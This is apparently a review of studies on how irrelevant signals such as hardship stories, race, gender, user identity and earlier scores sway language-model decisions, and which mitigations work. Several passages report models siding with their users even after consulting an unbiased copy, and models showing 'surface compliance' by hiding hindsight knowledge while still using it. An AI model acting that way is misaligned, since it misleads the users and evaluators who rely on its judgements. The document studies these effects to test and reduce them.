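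The third benchmark consisted of 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Negative texts raised Gemma's average probability of blaming everyone involved from zero to 7 percent. GPT-4.1's average verdicts changed by less than 3 points. Qwen became more lenient, and its probability of clearing the writer of the post was 47 percent with no added text, 73 percent after a neutral text and 79 percent after a negative one. Most of that increase again appeared with neutral text, so emotion does not explain it. The increase also runs against the general pattern in the study, in which unpleasant texts made models harsher towards other people.

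Images had similar but much weaker effects, of less than 2 points, in the two small models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them.

The ignore instruction had mixed results, although Shaw and colleagues concluded that the bias is "deeply embedded" and that instructions cannot easily remove it. In Qwen, the instruction cut the gap between neutral and negative texts by more than three-quarters, from 12.7 points to 2.8. In Gemma, the gap grew from 2.1 points to 3.1. In Llama, the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 8.0, but the fall measured from the prompt with no added text grew slightly, from 29.7 points to 31.1. GPT-4.1 showed little of the effect even without the instruction.

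Letting the model reason before it answered worked at least as well as the instruction, although Shaw and colleagues tested this only on Qwen, with 50 scenarios. The gap between neutral and negative texts was 11.3 points without reasoning and 1.2 points with it. Qwen still used the irrelevant text in its written reasoning. In one example, it noted that an unpleasant experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the choice. This suggests that the model was partly predicting what somebody in that mood would do, which is a plausible way to read a prompt that tells a story about "you" and then asks what you would do next.

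### Defendants' statements and emotional questions

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether a defendant's statement changes a model's verdict in criminal cases, where emotional appeals are routine. Wu used GPT-5.4 to generate 500 disputed cases, each with two alternative defendants, and had a practising lawyer review them. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each simulated juror gave a verdict with and without a statement in which the defendant sought sympathy, tried to justify the act or expressed remorse. Wu scored the verdicts for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

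The defendant's statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It made the average verdict more severe in 15 of the 20 models. The largest shift toward leniency was 0.55 points, in Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest toward severity was 0.59, in Qwen3. Simulated jurors sometimes took an expression of regret as an admission, or distrusted a polished speech.

These averages understate how often individual verdicts changed. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the statement softened 15.9 percent of verdicts and hardened 16.3 percent, but average severity rose by only 0.14 on the 15-point scale. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since Wu does not compare them with how often the same juror changes its verdict when the case stays the same.

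The design also cannot show that emotion caused a change in verdict. The version without a statement has no neutral passage in its place, and the statements contain arguments that a juror may properly consider, such as a claim of self-defence. They can also contain damaging facts. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict from not guilty to guilty and cited the defendant's "own admission", as a human juror might reasonably have done.

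To measure the effect of emotion more directly, Wu had the lawyer rate each statement for emotional force and remorse, then estimated how well these ratings predicted the change in severity. More emotional statements were associated with lighter verdicts in a modest majority of models, but with heavier verdicts in others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse was associated with lighter verdicts in some models and heavier ones in a few. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a more consistent effect, with no model showing a significant effect in the opposite direction. The more emotional statements may also have made different arguments, so this is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair would give. Still, it suggests that a test should check whether an emotional appeal harms the person making it, as well as whether it wins undue sympathy.

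Users can also express emotion in prompts that involve no applicant or defendant. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, and gave them to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy usually changed very little. The effects were smallest for school mathematics and medical exam questions, and more variable for questions about social situations. On the medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made only a modest further difference.

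However, accuracy, like drift, can miss changes that cancel out. If an angry opening makes a model get five questions wrong that it used to get right, and five others right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Something similar seems to have happened here. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose which emotion to put before each question, and it improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did. It could not have done so unless the emotion changed some of the answers.

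The medical result is only partly reassuring, because an exam question has one correct option and gives all the relevant facts. When a frightened patient asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday, the patient's fear could change how urgently the model recommends seeing a doctor, even if the model states no false medical facts. A test would need to compare the urgency of the model's advice across pairs of patients with identical symptoms but different levels of distress. It would also have to account for the fact that severe distress can itself be a symptom.

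### Why the results differ

The obvious difference between the two main studies is that Chun and Elkins gave their models a threshold rule that settled the case, while Shaw and colleagues asked what the model would do. A sad story can have little effect when a model only has to check whether 672 is less than 680.

Chun and Elkins made a small test of this idea with three borderline cases. In one, a student who has finished 40 percent of an assignment appeals under a rule that requires "substantial progress". Emotional stories raised the approval rate by 8.2 points, the largest shift among their core cases and variations, though the interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9. Approvals rose by 50 points in Llama-3-8B and by 37 in Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures are very rough because each model gave only 20 answers per version, and Chun and Elkins treat them as a reason for further study. In a borderline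 loan case, where the applicant's score was exactly 680, every valid answer was an approval, with or without a story, because the rule was still clear. These results would fit a model that applies numerical rules consistently but interprets "substantial" more generously after an emotional story.

The MoralChoice results complicate the explanation that models were suggestible because the cases lacked a clear answer, since negative texts had less effect on the dilemmas than on the easy scenarios. The gap between neutral and negative texts was 1.0 point on the dilemmas and 9.2 points on the easy scenarios for Llama, and 5.5 and 12.7 points for Qwen. Averaging may partly explain this, because both actions in a dilemma break some moral rule and shifts in opposite directions could cancel. A direct test would give the same models the same cases with and without the decisive rule, which neither team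 did.

Model size is another possible explanation, because Shaw and colleagues found the biggest shifts in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and GPT-4.1 is much larger. But when they compared sizes within three families of models, they found no consistent pattern. Gemma was steadier at 4 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but Qwen was less steady at 4 billion than at 1.7 billion, and Llama was less steady at 3 billion than at 1 billion. In the core cases of Chun and Elkins, the stories affected the open models, some of them quite small, no more than the commercial ones. Llama-3-8B had a drift of zero in those cases but was the most easily swayed model in both the immigration cases and the borderline appeal, so a small model may look safe on clear cases and fail on harder ones.

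Chun and Elkins showed that the type of signal matters. On the same cases and models, an order to approve raised the approval rate by 51 points, while a hardship story barely changed it. Other differences between signals remain untested. The stories in their prompts were about an applicant the model was judging, whereas the drunk man at the station grabbed the sleeve of "you", the person whose choice the model had to make. Rewriting the station scene so that he grabbed a stranger's sleeve instead would show whether it matters who the signal involves.

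Finding that pleas have no effect also gives a lender little evidence about the other items on its list. Christian and Mazor found large shifts when prompts stated a person's race and gender, and some tests for hiring bias found none until researchers added realistic detail to the prompts. The car lender would need separate pairs for ethnicity, staff notes and earlier scores. It would need to run them on the model and full prompt it intends to use, with enough borderline applicants to show what happens when the rule does not settle the case.

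## Telling the model to ignore the signal

A lender whose test turns up an unwanted effect will probably try the easiest remedy first, which is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore the signal. This sometimes works, but not reliably. In several experiments the instruction left the effect in place, and in the most direct test it moved decisions further from those the model made when it could not see the signal.

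### Race and gender

Christian and Mazor ran that test on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the 65 yes-or-no decisions from their work on race and gender. They ended the prompts with one of three instructions. In another condition, the user asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, and the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original, which was still in the conversation, and to judge only the rewritten case.

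The table gives the mean absolute distance from the blinded baseline in log-odds. A model that ignored race and gender completely would score 0.

| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no, with no further instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | 4.64 | 2.49 |
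| The decision "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person" | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A judgement of the rewritten case only | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction increased the distance in both models, but the gaps between groups mostly shrank. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore gender or to imagine not knowing it. In the rewriting condition, neither race nor gender had a significant effect on the answers.

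These results are compatible, since a model can treat two groups alike and still be far from its blinded baseline. Suppose a model that can't see gender gives an applicant log-odds of approval of −2, or a 12 percent chance. When it can see gender, it gives a man −1 (27 percent) and a woman with the same application −2.5 (8 percent). The gap between them is 1.5, and their average distance from the baseline is 0.75. When told to ignore gender, the model gives both +1 (73 percent). The gap is now zero, but the distance from the baseline is 3, and the model usually approves applicants it would usually have refused without knowing their gender.

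In the experiment, both models, when told to ignore race and gender, leaned further towards "yes" than their blinded baselines. Asking what the model would have decided without that information produced many more yeses, especially when the blinded answer was no.

Averages also hid reversals in individual cases. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 by default favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. On the same scholarship, Qwen shifted from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

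The table does not show how many applicants would have received a different answer, because even a large shift in log-odds may not change a near-certain "yes".

The baseline also seems to have used the plain question, without any instruction. An instruction might change a model's answer even when the case never mentions race or gender, which may explain some of the added distance. The result is the same for the applicant, but someone trying to fix the prompt needs to know whether the model is still reacting to race or only to the instruction about race.

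### Taking the user's side

Christian and Mazor also tested whether a model can ignore which party in a dispute is its user. They wrote 60 disputes about things like shared flats, loans and inheritance, each told from both points of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. The researchers varied only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first, then asked whether the model sided with "you" or "them".

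They measured how much the log-odds of siding with a given party rose when that party was the user. The average was 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. In a dispute where a model would otherwise be evenly split, an effect of 9.34 means it backs the user about 99 percent of the time, whichever side the user is on.

The instructions did little to reduce the effect in Qwen, where it stayed above 11. In GPT-4.1, telling the model to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the effect without removing it. Telling it not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking" changed the effect to −5.94, so the model sided against its users on average. In an evenly split dispute, it would back them only about 5 percent of the time. The instruction shifted the effect by about 15.3, when a shift of 9.34 would have removed the bias.

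As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments on newer models. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 are too old to show how current flagship models respond, but GPT-5.6 Luna also kept discarding reports in the urn game after being told to treat the participant's description as irrelevant.

### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool to question a copy of themselves that has not seen the applicant's race. The model writes a prompt, and the tool sends it to a fresh copy and returns the answer to the conversation.

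The models did not use the tool consistently. With no instruction about bias, GPT-4.1 consulted the copy in 3 percent of the race and gender cases and Qwen in none. When the models were told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted it in 24 percent and Qwen in 30 percent. When they were asked what they would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 consulted it in 35 percent and Qwen in 8 percent. When told "Do not discriminate," they almost never consulted it.

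The models' redacted prompts also sometimes revealed what they were meant to hide. In the two conditions where the models often used the tool, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but its pronouns revealed gender in 33 percent of its prompts under the "ignore" instruction and 18 percent under "if you didn't know". For Qwen these figures were 78 and 65 percent, and it sometimes stated the person's race or gender outright. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

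To test the tool with correct redactions, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's "yes" or "no". The models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blinded baseline than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. But an organisation that can redact a case correctly could use the copy's answer as its decision, without giving the model that knows the applicant's race a chance to overrule it.

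In the disputes, both models accepted their copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 percent of favourable verdicts and 76 percent of the others, while Qwen accepted 94 and 89 percent. Christian and Mazor give Qwen's overall rate as 85 percent, which is lower than both of its figures, so the figures either cover different sets of prompts or contain a mistake. With access to the copy, a significant bias towards the user remained under every instruction, though it was much smaller than with an instruction alone. The models were also poor at consulting the copy unprompted. Qwen hardly ever did so about a dispute, and GPT-4.1 often sent too little information for the copy to judge the case.

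Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and overrode it. The record of the consultation helps an auditor see these overrides, but it is weaker evidence of intent. The label "my side" was still in the conversation, so whatever made the model favour the user before it consulted the copy could have still affected its answer afterwards.

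### Earlier scores shown to a judge

An LLM judge that scores successive drafts of an answer may see the previous draft's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score pulls the new one towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality.

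Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. Others added a few lines saying that the text was a revision and giving the attempt number and its earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text, but they did not tell the judges this.

The added lines lowered the average score for all of the eight judges except Llama-3.1-8B. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Because many texts were close to the pass mark, moderate shifts changed many verdicts. The share of passes fell by 22.3 percentage points for Claude and 14.4 for GPT-4.1.

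A judge with no reason to distrust an earlier score may be justified in giving it some weight, since a real score would usually reflect something about the text. A warning to ignore the score removes that justification. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to score one summary solely on the criteria, and added that the metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tried the warning with and without the metadata, which separates the effect of the earlier score from that of the warning.

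| | Average score without the added lines | Average score with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the scores in both columns by about the same amount, so the difference between them remained. A first draft, which has no earlier score, would still receive about half a point more than an identical text labelled as a revision. Someone who looked only at the prompts with the added lines would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and might wrongly conclude that the warning had undone half of the damage.

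The warning did remove one part of the effect. Without it, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27, and with it the slope was almost zero. The judge now gave about the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but it still scored the text lower than when it saw no earlier score. A test that only compared different earlier scores would have made the warning look completely successful.

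Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the score widened the difference to −0.63 in this trial. All of these results come from one summary and one model.

The warning worked better in a second experiment, which used 441 cases from a company that checks whether messaging campaigns follow its rules. For 219 of them, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were an earlier decision. Without the warning, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the wrong label. The 95 percent interval for that change runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so the label could still have a modest effect. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 7 of the 163 cases it had classified correctly without the label, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning.

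The company's original classifier had got the other 222 cases wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of them when it could not see the old label and 11.3 percent when it could. With the warning, these figures rose to 29.7 and 22.5 percent. Seeing the old label still made corrections less likely, but with the warning GPT-4.1 corrected about as many cases as it had with neither the label nor the warning.

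### Where warnings and instructions have helped

The best recent evidence in favour of warnings concerns a different kind of misleading input. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked LLM judges whether an answer cited a document that a later one had replaced. The documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts saying that one replaced the other.

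In some prompts, the judge also received a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents replace which. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. They then presented the same faulty line in different ways. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same line, as an "unverified note" | Same line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
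|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the warning, three of the four judges recovered most or all of the catches they had lost because of the record. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude returned to its original level, but it had lost only eight catches, so its improvement did not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gemma, the only open model, recovered less than half of its lost catches. Changing only the wording, from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", did not return any judge to its original level.

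The warning that brought this recovery also removed a benefit of the record. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the record it flagged none, and when the warning was added it flagged 8 again. Gemini's count went from 6 to 0 and back to 6. These judges seem to have ignored the record altogether instead of weighing it case by case.

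Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wanted. The judge's catches and false alarms both returned roughly to their levels without the record. That is close to ideal for someone who wants the judge to disregard the record, but someone who needs the judge to use an imperfect record sensibly has lost its benefits along with its mistakes.

Shah and colleagues suggest two reasons why their warning worked better than Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning about earlier scores. Their warning described a specific, true defect in the misleading source, and the judge was given the evidence that contradicted that source. A judge scoring a summary has no comparable text that proves an earlier score wrong. The models Shah and colleagues tested were also newer, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 is recent too.

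Christian and Mazor report that two 2023 studies, Ganguli and colleagues' *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* and Tamkin and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, found that prompts against bias helped some models. The reduction in bias often came with less sensitivity to information that should have affected the decision. Tamkin and colleagues measured differences between groups, which also tended to shrink in Christian and Mazor's own experiment, so the two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

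Another weakness of the older dataset was that its prompts varied in unintended ways. When Christian and Mazor removed the words for race from its 9,450 prompts, 91 percent of the sets that should then have been identical were not. One case, about joining the army, described applicants aged 60 as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. Such differences make it hard to tell how much of a measured gap came from race, and so how much of it an instruction could have removed.

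Results for other signals are mixed. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a survey by Sumita and colleagues in which prompts that told models about a cognitive bias reduced it effectively. They also cite experiments by Lou and Sun in which instructions to ignore a number did not fully stop GPT-4's and Gemini's answers from shifting towards it. The instruction that Shaw and colleagues used to counter the effect of unpleasant scenes worked well in one small model and hardly at all in another, and anti-bias prompts have failed in realistic hiring tests. Chun and Elkins's loan cases don't show whether an instruction helps, because the hardship stories in them had no significant effect even without one.

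### Why an instruction can fail

The simplest explanation is that an instruction adds words to the prompt without removing any, so the model can still use the applicant's race in its calculation.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a concept can be detected inside a model that has been told not to mention it. (The title refers to a 1987 experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought hard to avoid.) The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to write short descriptions, sometimes telling it not to mention a particular concept, and trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal vectors. In the layer where forbidding a concept made the most difference, the average probe score was 0.16 for prompts that did not mention the concept, 0.79 for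 prompts that forbade it and 0.76 for prompts that asked for it.

Much of this is unsurprising, since a prompt that forbids polar bears contains the words "polar bear". But the score was still 0.66 when the prompt described the forbidden animal without naming it. Two other models showed similar traces. The instruction did work, in that the forbidden words never appeared in the outputs the researchers checked. Those outputs were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs from prompts that never raised it.

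There is good evidence that a model still represents a signal after being told to ignore it, but less evidence that the signal then affects what the model does. A probe can detect information the model doesn't use, and Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational. They also studied description writing, which may work differently from a loan decision.

Research on anchoring comes closer to showing a cause. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as how many fjords Norway has, after first asking whether the number was higher or lower than an anchor of 2,500. They then applied causal tracing to Llama-3.1-8B, which involves disrupting the model's processing of the prompt, restoring the internal vectors for one word at one layer, and measuring how much of the original answer comes back. Restoring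 the vectors for words related to the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network. The anchor apparently has its effect early, while the model is still processing the basic meaning of the prompt.

This analysis covered ten questions in one small model. Huang and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore the number. Telling models to think carefully about the question did not help. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect rose from 34.7 to 36.8 percent in Llama and from 40 to 43 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Making the model set out its own standard before answering cut Llama's share to 24.7 percent but left Qwen's almost unchanged at about 41 percent.

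The order of the prompt may therefore matter. In models of this type, the vectors for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so an instruction can change how the model processes the case only if it comes before the case. Christian and Mazor put their instructions after the case. Shaw and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt and got mixed results, so moving the instruction is worth testing but may not help.

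A model's confidence also seems to matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted a misleading number when they were confident of their answer and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not the answer was right. That would fit the results for hardship stories, which made little difference where a credit score settled the case. It also suggests that an instruction is most likely to be needed in borderline cases.

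Some researchers argue that forbidding something makes it more influential. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely right after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. The researchers also switched off individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and found that slightly more heads suppressed the forbidden word than promoted it.

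This is weak support for a rebound. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the probability of X might fall with distance even if the prompt had mentioned X without forbidding it. The largest model in the set, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find a general rebound either. Across their models and measurements, asking for a concept usually left stronger traces than forbidding it.

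*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a more relevant case, in which a model that already has the answer to a problem writes out the reasoning for it. Telling the model not to reveal the answer tied the reasoning more closely to that answer. The proposed explanation is that a model must keep the answer active to check that it isn't revealing it. Supplying a plan for the structure of the reasoning worked better than the prohibition. The explanation fits this result but remains an interpretation.

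None of these mechanisms explains why GPT-4.1 sided against its users. To answer as if the user's identity were unknown, a model has to estimate what it would have said without that information, or at least the direction and size of the bias in its present answer. Christian and Mazor argue that models cannot do this accurately. Their results support this, since the instruction that most directly asked for such an estimate produced the largest distance in the race and gender cases. A model that cannot measure its own bias may correct too little, too much or in a case that needed no correction. The reversals in the scholarship decision and the disputes look like overcorrection.

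The experiment shows the failure but not its internal cause. A model asked what it would have decided might, for instance, predict what a fair-minded person would say instead of trying to simulate itself. Nobody has yet traced an overcorrection inside a model the way Huang and colleagues traced an anchor.

### Forgetting what happened after a date

The signal a model should ignore can also be something it learned in training, which editing the prompt won't remove. This problem arises when researchers test a model's forecasting on past events. For example, they might ask it to predict an election as if it were still the month before, although the result was in its training data.

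The instructions for such tests can be detailed. One prompt in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tells the model to use only information that was public before a given date and to leave out anything it is unsure about. The model must also list every fact it relies on and the date each first became public. A reviewer can check those dates, but a model that has learned the result could still use that knowledge to pick early facts that point to it, and every date would be correct.

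*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses the term *surface compliance* for cases where a model avoids mentioning later events but still forecasts better than it would if it did not know about them. The study therefore scores the forecasts instead of reading the reasoning. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose the evidence available before an election made it a toss-up. An honest forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. A model that has seen the result may write a balanced account of the polls and then give the winner 85 percent, which scores 0.02. One such forecast could be luck, but a consistent advantage over many questions would be hard to explain without the later knowledge. The study concludes that telling a model to forget does not reproduce true ignorance.

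A user can look for the same leak by comparing two sets of questions of similar difficulty, one about events before the end of the model's training data and one about events after it. If the model does much better on the first set despite the instruction, it is probably still using what it learned. The test's main weakness is that questions from different periods are rarely equally hard.

### When to use an instruction and how to check it

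When the signal is a separate field, such as an ethnicity or an earlier score, deleting the field is simpler than telling the model to ignore it. An instruction is more useful when the signal is mixed with facts the model should consider, as in a hardship letter, or when the signal comes from the model's training. An instruction can also be added to other measures with little effort, as long as a test shows that it does no harm.

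There is little evidence on wording, but some choices look better than others. The car lender could write "decide only on the credit score, the income and the monthly payments; the staff notes are incomplete and often out of date", if that is true of the notes. This names the permitted facts and gives a specific reason to distrust the notes. General appeals not to be biased did badly in Christian and Mazor's experiments, and asking the model to imagine not knowing something did worse in the race and gender cases.

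The check needs a sample of cases in which somebody has removed the signal by hand. The lender runs every case in four versions, with and without the signal and with and without the instruction, and then makes these comparisons:

1. Between the two versions that contain the instruction. Any difference is the effect that the signal still has.
2. Between the two versions without the signal. Any difference is due to the instruction itself, like the quarter-point rise in GPT-4.1's scores.
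3. Between the version with both the signal and the instruction and the version with neither. This is the distance from the blinded baseline.

For each comparison, the lender needs the mean absolute shift as well as the average change. If the gap between ethnic groups shrinks but the distance from the baseline grows, the lender should reword the instruction or drop it.

The sample should also include some cases with changed evidence, because an instruction that makes the model disregard the credit score along with the staff notes has failed, even if every comparison above comes out at zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 responded very differently to the same warning, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another, and the lender needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

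## Withholding the signal from the input

If redaction removes the signal completely, the deciding model gives its blinded baseline. It is hard to remove all of the signal without also removing admissible facts. Several designs address this problem, and the more thorough ones take more work.

### Dropping fields and masking words

The easiest method is to leave out a whole field, such as a date of birth or a draft's earlier score. This takes a line of code and treats every case alike, but it also discards any admissible information in the field. A "title" field, for instance, reveals gender when it contains "Mrs" but may show a relevant qualification when it contains "Dr". Dropping a field also fails if the same information appears elsewhere. An employer that drops the name Margaret Ellis and her year of birth may still pass on an email address that begins "margaret.ellis66".

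Rule-based masking replaces names, pronouns and other listed words in the text with placeholders. Even one name can be hard to mask. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a program that hid company names in news headlines to keep a model from using what it remembered about the company. The program had to search for partial and abbreviated names to catch "Costco" as well as "Costco Wholesale Corporation", and other details in some headlines still identified the company.

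Masking takes little effort, and anyone can inspect its rules. But a rule that masks every date also hides how long an applicant has worked. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text instead of blanking them out. That may suit research on a large collection of documents, but in a job application, a substitute employer or college would be a false statement about the applicant.

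### Rewriting the case for a fresh model

A language model can catch signals that no list of words covers. One model writes a neutral version of the case, and a second model decides from that version alone. This adds a model call and some delay to every case. The second model needs a new session, because rewriting within the same conversation failed in Christian and Mazor's experiments.

The idea of rewriting a prompt before answering it goes back at least to *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023). Weston and Sukhbaatar gave Llama-2-70B-chat 200 factual questions to which the user had added an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure".

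| What the answering model saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The question with the opinion | 62.8 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7 |
| The original and a rewritten version together | 74.5 |
| The rewritten version only | 80.3 |
| A question that never contained an opinion | 82.0 |

Rewriting the input recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy, while the instruction alone recovered less than half. Keeping the original next to the rewrite removed much of the gain. The rewritten version also included the instruction, but leaving it out lowered accuracy only slightly. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

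Their method used a single rewrite, and later systems have added checks. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks whether each detail is needed before removing it. The method is for users who mention who they are when they ask a question, such as someone who writes "I am a high school student" before asking what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males.

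1. A small model trained to find particular kinds of words marks every term for the user's age, gender, race, religion, education or employment.
2. A language model decides, for each term, whether removing it would change the facts or rules needed to answer. In the example, the answer depends on "Jewish" but not on "high school student". If the model is unsure, its prompt tells it to keep the term.
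3. The model deletes the smallest clause containing the unneeded term and leaves the rest of the question as it was. The answering model sees only the result.

An optional last step adapts the style of the finished answer to the user, for example by making it easier to read. If a check shows that this changed the meaning, the user gets the neutral answer instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models with 18 identities on four benchmarks. They measured the average distance between a model's score under each identity and its mean score across all 18. The table gives this spread in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

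| Benchmark | No precaution | Told not to use the user's identity | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The instruction increased the spread in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Rewriting reduced it in all 12, by an average of 69 percent compared with no precaution and 64 percent compared with the instruction. The paper's abstract gives 77 and 45 percent, which do not match simple averages of its results. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 answered 80.5 percent of questions correctly after rewriting and 80.3 percent when the questions never mentioned an identity.

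Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and approved 98.8 percent. The model's mistakes included removing relevant details, such as "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and keeping irrelevant ones, such as "I am a full-time worker" in front of a question about whether Americans are working longer hours.

These results are good, but the task was easy. In most prompts, the identity was stated in a separate sentence before a question that did not need it, and deleting that sentence made all 18 versions identical. The study did not cover identities that a user only hints at, and none of its questions asked for a decision about a person. In a job application, clues to the applicant's identity are usually mixed in with the qualifications.

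### Filling in a fixed form

An employer can also use a fixed form, like the one an extractor would fill in from a hardship letter to the car lender, so that the deciding model receives no free text. If the rule is simple enough, ordinary code can make the decision from the answers.

This design takes the most work to set up because somebody has to write and test the questions for every type of job. It also misses anything the questions don't cover, such as the unpaid work of an applicant who has kept a charity's accounts for ten years. A box for "other relevant facts" would let her mention this work, but it would also let free text back in.

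The form fails when a question asks for an opinion. If the extractor has to rate an applicant's "professionalism" from 1 to 5, her name or hardship story can affect the rating. The deciding model then receives a 3 with no information about what produced it. It is safer to ask for facts that can be checked against the letter, and to store the sentence each answer is based on for auditors.

### Redacting a job application

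Suppose a builders' merchant is hiring an office manager. Its rule requires an office qualification and at least five years of managing staff. The table shows an application before and after redaction.

| Original line | Masked by rule | Rewritten by a model | What the rewrite still reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Ellis, born 12 May 1966 | [NAME], born [DATE] | Left out | Nothing |
| I finished my secretarial course in 1985. | I finished my secretarial course in [DATE]. | Has a secretarial qualification. | Probably a woman, perhaps an older one |
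| I then spent six years at home with my children. | No change | Left out | Nothing |
| I have managed eight staff at a dental surgery since 2004. | I have managed eight staff at a dental surgery since [DATE]. | Has managed eight staff at a dental surgery for 22 years. | Almost certainly over 40 |
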